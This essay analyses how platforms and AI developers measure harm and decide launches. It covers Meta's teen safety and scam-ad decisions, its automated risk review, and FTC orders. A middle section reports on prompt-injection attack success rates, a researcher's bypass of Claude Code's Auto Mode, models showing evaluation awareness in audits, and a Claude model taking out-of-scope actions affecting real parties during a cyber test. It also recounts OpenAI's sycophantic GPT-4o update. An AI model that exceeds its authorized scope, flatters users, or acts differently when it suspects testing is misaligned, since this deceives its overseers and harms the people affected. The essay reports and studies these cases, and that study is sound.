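Totals of removed content are even harder to interpret. Platformer compares the 134 million pieces of scam content that Meta had removed by early November 2025 with the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024, and takes this as some evidence that Meta does worse. That inference seems too strong, because the totals cover different things over different periods. A company may also remove more scams because it has more of them, or fewer because managers limit how much revenue enforcement can cost. Platformer acknowledges that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams, which a comparison would need. Meta replied that the leaked documents behind the story gave a selective view, focusing on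 its attempts to assess the problem rather than what it did about it.

### Asking the users

A company can also ask people what happened to them. Claims Journal (2026) reports from a court filing that 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 told Meta in a survey that they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on the app. In testimony included in the filing, Instagram head Adam Mosseri said that Meta does not generally share its survey results and called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic." Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the survey was from 2021.

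Mosseri has a point, because teenagers can misremember and those who had a bad experience may be more likely to answer. Small changes in wording also matter. The share of teenagers who have ever seen something isn't comparable with the share who saw it in the past week. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, reproduced Instagram survey questions in a submission to the regulator Ofcom, and the one on nudity begins "Have you ever seen." By contrast, Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026) reports from the same court filing that 8.4% of the young respondents had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, within the past week.

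But surveys can find harm that prevalence leaves out. A 13-year-old may not want to see an image that the rules allow. Surveys also count people, while prevalence counts posts or views, and a tiny share of views can affect a large share of people. If one in 1,000 images on a teenager's feed is unwanted nudity and the teenager sees 200 images a week, the chance of seeing none in a week is 0.999^200, or about 82%. So about 18% of such teenagers would see at least one that week, though the company could truthfully report a prevalence of 0.1%. These inputs are invented, and real exposure is less evenly spread, but the example shows why a company's low prevalence does not refute its users' complaints.

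### Attack success rates

Agent security teams use nearly the same arithmetic. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a test: successful attempts ÷ all attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1−p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

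1 − (1−p)^k.

If an agent resists 99.5% of attacks, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.995^200, or about 37%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what came before, but real results don't fit that assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the easy ones are broken early and further attempts achieve little against the rest. If half of all scenarios were impossible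 to break and each attempt on the other half had a 1% chance of success, the average success rate per attempt would still be 0.5%, but 200 attempts would succeed in only 43% of scenarios.

An adaptive attacker causes the opposite error. The attacker studies why an attempt failed and changes the next one, so p rises during the attack. The formula then understates the danger, possibly by a lot, because the measured p came from attacks not tuned to this target.

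Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes two tests of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but it was enough to show that the rate isn't zero.

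The success rate also doesn't measure how often attacks occur. Suppose 5 million people use an agent, and each agent comes across a planted instruction once every 100 days. That is 50,000 attempts a day, so a success rate of 0.5% means 250 hijacked agents daily. Cutting the rate to 0.01% would reduce that to five. But if criminals noticed that the attacks were profitable and planted a hundred times as many, the count would rise to 500 with no change in the agent. Only the agent's operator can estimate the number of attempts well, much as only a platform can count its views. The daily average can also mislead, because an attacker who finds a text that works will send it to everyone, so there might be thousands of victims in one day after many days with few.

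### What recent tests found

Anthropic breaks down its results by setting, number of attempts and whether additional safeguards were used. The Anthropic figures below come from coverage of its system cards (the reports a developer issues with a new model) by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The OpenAI figure comes from a secondary report, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table is a better guide to how results vary than to today's risk.

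| Model and setting (2026) | Test design | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface (February) | Up to 200 attempts | 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th; 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding (May) | Adaptive attacker, single attempts | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser (May) | Professional testers, 129 web environments kept out of training, 10 tries each | 31.5% before safeguards | VentureBeat |
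| Claude Fable 5, coding (June) | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, browser (July) | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test (July) | 15 attempts | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol, instructions planted in outside content (October) | OpenAI's own test | 2.87% | Cross |

An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but was easily compromised when it operated a graphical interface, so a developer that reports one number per model can choose from very different results. The rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or environments. Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.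 If exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 13 of the 129 environments, and none succeeded in the rest, the rate would be 1% per attempt and 10% per environment.

The fall from 31.5% to zero in the browser within two months looks like real progress, though safeguards may account for part of it. In June, Anthropic had also reported that Claude Mythos 5 got the best result to date on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But the true rate in the browser could still be above zero. When a test finds no successes in n trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ n, which is 2.3% for 129 clean scenarios. The rule covers only attacks like those in the test, as Rehberger's result against Auto Mode shows.

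Google's Gemini 4 illustrates the same difficulty. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have achieved any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in making this claim, but if the claim is true, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in earlier known benchmarks and failed only on a harder one.

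Public challenges bring in attackers whom the developer did not choose. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited anyone to email his assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. This is encouraging, particularly since the only protection besides the model's training was a short list of rules. But the assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers learned little from their failures. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. Irarrázaval also found that obvious attacks made it more likely to treat later emails in the same batch as suspicious, and he changed the setup so that it read each email separately. In a real attack, an assistant would receive one malicious email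 among hundreds of ordinary ones, with no warning.

Awareness of testing is a wider problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. These audits are not prompt injection tests, but an agent that is more careful when it suspects a test would score too well on both.

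Teams need a separate rate for agents that exceed their authority without any attacker, which is the share of runs in which the agent does something nobody authorized. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 11% and 35%. The figure does not describe an ordinary customer's agent, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general release models were off.

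### Which numbers could hold back a launch

A written release threshold is a limit, set before testing, that a product must meet to launch. Platforms also use guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. A proactive rate doesn't work for either purpose, since it can improve while the service gets worse. Prevalence by views is more promising. During a feature's trial, analysts can check whether users who have the feature see more abuse than those who don't, and they can ask both groups the same survey questions.

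The best measure for an agent is probably the share of scenarios in which a capable attacker, working against the product as customers will get it, succeeds at least once within a stated number of attempts. A success rate per attempt is easier to make look small. The rule should also name the tester. Stamos quotes the columnist Matt Levine's principle that "the thing that you measure will get gamed," and a product team that picks its own attackers can meet almost any limit by picking weak ones.

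A written threshold may not include a number. Anthropic has written thresholds for biological risk, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions and agrees with the latest one on biology, but he wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. Unless that result is specified, the decision rests with whoever interprets the data.

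Rates work worst for rare, severe harm. By the rule of thumb above, a company needs about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that failures are rarer than one in 100, and about 3 million to support a claim of one in a million. No team of skilled attackers can run 3 million trials. An average also counts every failure equally. If the 250 hijackings a day in the earlier example cost $20 each, they cost $150,000 in a month. A single $500,000 hijacking would do more damage than all of those combined but would barely change the success rate.

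A company can set a threshold for severe harm without knowing how often the harm occurs. *Agents of Chaos* points out that testers often need only one concrete counterexample to demonstrate a vulnerability. A company could rule that if testers get an agent to pay a stranger even once, the agent cannot launch with the ability to make payments until engineers have fixed the fault and the testers have tried again. Applied strictly, this rule might keep every useful agent off the market, since OpenAI itself doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection. A workable version would instead test the limits around the agent, such as a spending cap that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Testers can check whether a hijacked agent can exceed the cap, which is much easier than estimating how often somebody will hijack it.

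## When safety work costs growth or revenue

Platforms usually test a safety change on a small share of users, like any other feature. If the change makes people scroll less or advertisers spend less, the loss appears within weeks in figures that senior managers already follow. The safety benefit may take years to appear, and often nobody measures it. The decision whether to launch the change tends to fall to someone responsible for growth or revenue.

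The imbalance is made worse because a test can show clearly that a safety feature reduced usage but leave it uncertain whether the feature prevented rare harms. Suppose a company gives a safety feature to 1 million users and compares them with another million who don't have it. People spend an average of 30 minutes a day on the app, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 40 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 0.06 minutes, so a drop of 1% (18 seconds) is more than five standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. Now suppose that blackmailers target 20 users in the group without the feature during the test and 10 in the group with it. The feature may have halved the harm, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 15.

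Managers also have to explain a drop in metrics, but a manager who leaves a setting alone probably never has to explain the harm that continues. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Instagram, testified about this pressure before a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, he said colleagues feared large declines from any safety feature that users had to opt out of. Several levels of leadership would then have had to explain to their own bosses why they were lowering the metrics.

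The best-documented examples come from Meta. In two of the three below, staff had quantified the safety measure's benefit and found it large, so a lack of measurement can't be the whole explanation.

### Private accounts for teenagers

On a private Instagram account, only followers can see what the user posts, and strangers can't comment. Around 2019, internal researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default, which they thought would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. The growth team estimated that the change would also reduce Instagram's monthly active teenagers by 1.5 million a year. Instagram did not launch the change that year, and one safety researcher allegedly complained that safety was supposed to be the whole point of the team.

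These figures come from the plaintiffs' side of a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms, in which school districts cited internal documents in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a press release from the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, also gives the growth team's estimate and dates it to 2020. The 5.4 million figure comes from a summary of the filings on HKPinoyTV, a much weaker source. Meta told Scripps News, in a story carried by KOAA, that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions," and that it has made real changes to protect teenagers for over a decade.

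If both estimates were right, the change would have prevented nearly 2 billion unwanted interactions in a year, or about 1,300 for every teenage user lost. But there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. An unwanted interaction might be a tiresome comment or the first message from a predator, while a teenage user had obvious value to a company whose staff were still writing in 2024 that acquiring new teen users was "mission critical" to Instagram. The company could therefore side with the growth team without anyone disputing the safety team's estimate.

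Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default in stages, beginning in 2021, although Malwarebytes and the Tech Oversight Project both date the change to 2024. Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021) announced that new users under 16 (under 18 in some countries) would start with private accounts. Teenagers who already had public accounts only got a notification about the benefits of switching. *Instagram makes teen accounts private as pressure mounts on the app* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that in September 2024 Instagram extended the default to everyone under 18 and began moving existing accounts too, starting with four countries. The default therefore came about two years after the 2019 proposal for new users under 16, and about five years after it for most older teenagers and for those who had already joined.

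The 2021 version was probably the less damaging one for Instagram's business. Teenagers who already had public accounts might have resented a forced switch because they had followers to lose, while newcomers had no followers yet. In Meta's tests, eight out of ten young people accepted the private setting when they signed up. This suggests that most newcomers had no strong objection, though it doesn't refute the growth team's estimate of how many teenagers would remain active.

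By 2024, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was presenting the wider change as good business. He told Axios (*Instagram overhauls teen accounts with sweeping privacy, age-verification changes*, 2024) that earning parents' trust would be in the company's interest "over the long run." If he was right, the earlier estimate had counted only the short-term commercial effects. But dozens of states had sued Meta in 2023, so waiting had also become more expensive, and the public record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

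### The Take a Break reminder

Instagram's Take a Break feature, introduced in 2021, suggests that teenagers pause after using the app for a set time. At first they had to turn it on themselves. Mosseri wrote that year that more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminder kept it on.

Very few teenagers had set the Take a Break reminder. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that at one point only 1.8% of them used it, according to an internal document shown in the Oakland trial. Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, testified to lower figures. He said that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted the tools against excessive use, and that his team found fewer than 0.165% had turned on Take a Break and then taken one. The figures may differ because they count different things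 or come from different dates. Even at 1.8%, the 90% of users who Mosseri said kept the reminder would be only about 16 of every 1,000 teenagers.

Volichenko's team argued for turning the reminder on by default for younger teenagers, since people are far more likely to use a feature that is already on. Management refused. He testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Those metrics cover how long and how often people use Meta's products.

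With break reminders, the conflict was total because a reminder that works makes people use the app less. The safety team counts that drop in use as success and the company counts it as a loss, so better measurement would only have made the loss clearer. Private accounts are different, because a teenager can be safe from strangers and still use Instagram every day.

Volichenko is one former employee, and coverage of his testimony does not identify who refused. Some of his answers to Meta's lawyer also helped the company. He agreed that even the low adoption rate meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and that a reminder triggered by long sessions would miss someone who opens the app many times a day. Asked whether Meta's communication about the tool had been a sham, he replied, "No, it was accurate." He complained instead that the team's goal had not been ambitious enough. He had raised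 the low numbers with his manager, who told him not to worry because the team existed partly to protect Meta in coming lawsuits.

Mosseri told the court that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped," and that he wished Instagram had fixed the problem sooner. Instagram turned them on by default for teenagers in late 2024, and Mosseri said this made the early figures "entirely moot." Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, pointed out that the change came after the states had sued. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used the feature.

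The new default seems to have worked much better than the invitation. Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept their default restrictions on. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.8%, because it covers more than Take a Break and because users under 16 need a parent's consent to switch the restrictions off. Still, the difference is so large that the default probably mattered more than anything in the reminder's design.

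Slothouber also raised internal messages about a presentation for Mosseri on problematic content that teenagers see. The designers discussed advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data he would see because of his "litigation exposure." Mosseri said he had not known about the exchange, but that it made sense for staff to check that their information was accurate. If lawyers do remove such data, an executive may see precise estimates of lost activity but very little information about the harm.

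### How the Oakland trial ended

The trial opened on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the plaintiffs, and ended without a verdict on whether Meta had misled anyone, because the states and Meta announced a settlement eight days later. Mark Zuckerberg was still expected to testify at the time, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was to decide liability herself, with the eight jurors serving only as advisers (The Next Web, *‘The young ones are the best ones’*). She approved the deal after a hearing in which she also raised concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Volichenko had testified that Instagram staff routinely put privilege labels on material the company would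 not want the public to see.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts Meta's payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) puts it at about $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas. Meta says about $5.3 billion of this depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. The remaining $12.7 billion is about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

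The settlement's rules on product design may matter more than the money. Users under 18 get a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also prompt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use and keep their Instagram accounts private by default. An independent auditor will check compliance each year for five years and can take concerns to the attorneys general. So Instagram's managers can no longer weigh these defaults against time spent on the app, at least in the participating states. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

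### Scam advertising

The cost of safety work is easy to state in dollars when the work is removing scam ads. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the two reporters' stories, which draw on documents from Meta's finance, safety, lobbying and engineering staff. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive," saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure.

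Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win ad auctions, so Meta sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each one. Stone said these "penalty bids" were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that both scam reports and total ad revenue fell slightly in tests. If revenue did fall, the policy was at least not a simple way to profit from fraud. Meta was also more lenient with big customers. It could flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active.

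According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of 2025, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," wrote the manager overseeing the work. Stone replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

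Meta's other figures give each side some support. The scam ads that posed the highest legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, so $135 million is less than 4% of that revenue. The team could have blocked somewhat more than 4% without exceeding the limit, because other advertisers can buy the space a blocked ad leaves empty. But Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the limit, which is hard to reconcile with a strict cap unless legitimate advertisers replaced most of the lost sales. Stone's reply is therefore plausible for the company as a whole, but the manager's message suggests that the staff doing the work treated the limit as real.

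It is harder for Meta to explain why it disbanded its China anti-fraud team, because the team's results were quick and easy to measure. Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, and calculated that about 19% of it came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a late 2024 document, the team was then "asked to pause" as a result of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck." Meta disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

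Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said. Stone replied that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded but told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also reports Stone's statement that the teams doubled their goal for reducing scams and that user reports of scam ads fell by well over 50% in 15 months. A global effort could justify moving people away from one country, but it does not explain why Meta lifted its freeze on new Chinese ad agencies to "unlock" revenue. Half of the ad sales from the newly verified agencies broke Meta's safety rules, and Meta restored the freeze in late 2024.

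In a smaller episode in May 2025, staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had generated $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled many of these accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and even then wanted to confirm that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said that the numbers weren't final and that enforcement removed many dozens of accounts. But the safety staff were seeking the growth team's consent to enforce existing rules, much as Facebook's Civic Integrity team had to win approval for its countermeasures.

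Regulators could make it more expensive to do nothing. Meta had estimated that verifying the identity of every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided against it. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and has now verified more than 90% of them. When Taiwan threatened Meta with a $180,000 fine for every unverified scam ad, staff calculated that the fines would exceed all of Meta's profits there, and Meta rushed to comply. Stone disputes that Meta tries to stall regulation, and says verification works best alongside other measures.

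### OpenAI's sycophantic update

An AI company can make a similar mistake without any fight over revenue. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The training had rewarded the model partly for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened another that kept flattery in check. Before launch, the model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of ordinary users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to measure what they had noticed, so it followed the users' response and launched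 the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had the weakest grade of authority, since OpenAI consulted them and launched anyway. They had described only a vague impression, and OpenAI's account mentions no formal objection, so it would be an exaggeration to say that executives overrode a safety veto. OpenAI had an incentive to blame a missing test, which is less embarrassing than a disregarded warning, but it did volunteer that the warning existed.

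OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, while Instagram took years to change its defaults. Anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery, and OpenAI had the previous model ready to restore. Meta's problems were much less visible from outside, and fixing them meant a lasting loss of activity or revenue.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. This addresses the right weakness, because short user tests favor whatever people like immediately. An agent that asks permission less often would probably do well in such a test too, and a trial of a few weeks might not include a single hijacked payment. The promise will matter only if someone can enforce it when the product is popular.

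### What a safety veto can cost

Safety staff can also make mistakes that harm other people. The manager who cited Meta's revenue limit noted that it covered "benign" ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. A small shop that finds most of its customers through Instagram could lose much of its income if software mistook it for a fraud. That risk is a legitimate reason to require strong evidence before a ban.

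The 95% rule implies how heavily a company weighs the risk of banning an honest business. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, H the harm prevented by banning a fraud, and C the harm done by banning an honest business. A ban is worthwhile if pH > (1−p)C. At p = 0.95, the two sides are equal when C = 19H, so a company that does nothing below 95% acts as if one wrongful ban were as bad as leaving 19 frauds alone. Meta's actual rule was less extreme, because it charged suspected frauds higher prices. But if 1,000 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being frauds, the rule keeps about 800 frauds on the platform to protect about 200 honest businesses. Asking all 1,000 for identification would seem fairer than banning them or charging them more.

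Safety restrictions also take away things some users want. Meta argued in 2021 that young creators may need public accounts to build a following, and added in its 2026 statement that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the states accepted some of the logic, since the limits tighten if YouTube and TikTok join. Scam ads moved in a similar way. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its systems showed their ads more often in other countries, and staff acknowledged that the harm moved with them. An estimate of the harm prevented in one place can therefore be too high.

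A veto can also delay protection. If a reviewer had refused to release Take a Break until it was on by default, the few teenagers who chose it in 2021 would have gone without it. Delay matters less when the protection barely works. Malwarebytes cites an independent audit from September 2025 that found fewer than one in five of 47 publicized Instagram safety features worked as described. Holding back the faulty ones would have deprived teenagers of little protection and might have kept some parents from being falsely reassured.

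Delaying an AI model's release does more harm when the model would replace a more vulnerable one. Claude Opus 5, for example, did far better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's browser tests. If a reviewer had held back Opus 5 for a month over an unrelated fault, customers might have spent that month using Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack.

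## Reviews before launch on platforms, and the laws behind them

A safety objection carries the most weight when someone must deal with it before the product can ship. For years, reviewers at Meta had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before teams could release them to billions of users. The reviewers asked whether a change could violate privacy, harm minors or spread toxic content. In 2025 Meta began handing most of these decisions to software and to the teams that build the features.

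### Meta's review before and after 2025

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report, draws on internal documents and on current and former employees, several of them anonymous. Before the change, people did almost all of what Meta called privacy and integrity reviews. The reviewers could evidently delay a launch and perhaps refuse one, but the report doesn't establish how often they did either, or how often executives overrode them.

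Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project, and in most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before it launches. A person may still review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants more advice, but human review is no longer the default, and the team decides whether to request one. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments this way.

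Suppose a team wants to show people which of their friends are nearby. A human reviewer might ask what a violent former partner could do with the feature, and hold it until the team had an answer. The automated system might detect that the feature uses location and require a consent screen, which the team adds and marks as done. If the questionnaire doesn't prompt anyone to think about former partners, that risk may never come up.

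Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions," that people would still handle "novel and complex issues," and that it audits decisions no human has assessed. But the internal documents show it was also considering automation in areas that are not all easy to call low-risk, including AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity matters such as violent content and falsehoods.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Another former employee thought the faster pace might be self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.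 Krieger did see room to streamline the reviews. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, thought automation could remove duplicated work, as long as people oversaw it.

The weakest part of the design is probably the choice of when to involve a person. A team that expects a reviewer to object has the least reason to ask for one, so the projects most in need of human judgment may be the least likely to get it. Meta's audits can only partly make up for this. If software approves 27,000 projects a year and 1% of them have a serious flaw, that is 270 flawed launches. An audit of a random 5% would find about 13 of them, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate but leaves some 257 flawed features in use. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 90%, which would produce 27,000 automated decisions out of 30,000.)

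A year later, Meta was presenting the change as a success. Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts "tens of thousands" of reviews annually and wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default." The AI fills in forms, checks proposals against laws around the world, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Catching problems that early is an advantage over a review just before launch.

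Protti also writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check for accuracy. He doesn't say in the post whether experts check every result, which would make the process much stricter than the one NPR described, or only a sample, in which case it may be the same process. He also gives no figures for errors or for launches that reviewers stopped.

Meta's reviewers may also have lost formal power. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a February 2025 report in The Information that privacy teams might lose their authority over decisions to delay launches. Even without that change, the new process gives reviewers less authority over most projects. They could once hold a launch, but now a system at most sets conditions, and the project team itself certifies that it has met them.

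### What the FTC orders required

Meta could not abolish the privacy half of its review because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had made it compulsory. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had shared user information with outside app developers after telling users they could restrict who saw it. The company denied wrongdoing but accepted an order that, according to the FTC (2024), required a privacy program covering current and future products. Independent assessors would check the program.

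The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, led to a second case. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, partly by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. Facebook settled in July 2019. Protti (2020), giving the company's side in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy*, says it agreed to a fundamental shift in its approach as well as a $5 billion fine. The FTC could not amend its old order until a federal court approved the settlement in April 2020 (FTC, 2020).

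The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to conduct a review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that collects, uses or shares users' information. The review must assess the risks to that information, the safeguards, and whether users have had proper notice. Facebook must also record the result, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

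Riskier products, which include anything completely new, directed at minors, or using health, financial or biometric data, also need a written statement. It has to list known safeguards that Facebook chose not to adopt and give the reason for each. This requirement is unusually good because a manager who rejects a safeguard to protect growth has to leave a record of it. Every quarter, the compliance officers send these statements and a list of all review decisions to the independent assessor and to the chief executive, whom the order names as Mark Zuckerberg. The lists would show how often reviewers rejected a product, but the FTC gets them only on request and the public doesn't get them.

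The order also protects the people in charge of the program. Facebook can remove a designated compliance officer, including the chief privacy officer for product, only by a majority vote of a committee of independent directors. The same committee controls the assessor's removal and meets with the assessor every quarter without management present. The assessor may not rely primarily on management's assertions.

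Even so, the review clause gives no one a veto. It requires Facebook to record a rejection but does not specify what must happen next. It also does not require a human reviewer, and the order directs Facebook to adjust its program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods." Meta can therefore argue that an AI review complies. It would have more trouble arguing that letting a product team confirm its own work is an adequate safeguard, particularly for products aimed at minors.

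Integrity review had weaker legal backing than privacy review. The word "integrity" appears throughout the 2020 order, but the order defines it as "the protection of information from unauthorized destruction, corruption, or falsification." This is the information security sense of the word, which doesn't cover hate speech or self-harm. A reviewer could have cited the order when raising concerns about a teenager's location data, but not when warning that a live video feature would broadcast suicides. So when Meta automated both kinds of review in 2025, the order limited what it could do to privacy review but not to integrity review.

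In May 2023, the FTC tried to go further. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* reports that the assessor's first review found the foundations of Meta's privacy program in place, but also gaps that called for substantial additional work. The agency proposed that Meta release no new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program fully complied and had no material gaps. This would have let an outsider hold up every launch at the company, including safety features as well as risky ones. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) shows that the proposal became tied up in the question of whether the agency had authority to modify the order at all.

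### Twitter launches Spaces

Twitter came under its own consent order in 2011, after break-ins by hackers. The order required an information security program and regular outside assessments. It covered the security and privacy of users' nonpublic information but, like Facebook's order, did not cover content moderation.

In May 2021 Twitter opened Spaces, its live audio rooms, to users with more than 600 followers. *Twitter Spaces is being used by the Taliban and white nationalists* (Dwoskin, Oremus and colleagues, 2021) reports that shortly before the launch, senior executive Kayvon Beykpour acknowledged in a presentation that people would probably break the rules in the rooms. Staff had asked whether Twitter would scan the audio for violations. Managers told them that the technology did not exist, and that moderators could not listen to tens of thousands of conversations in many languages.

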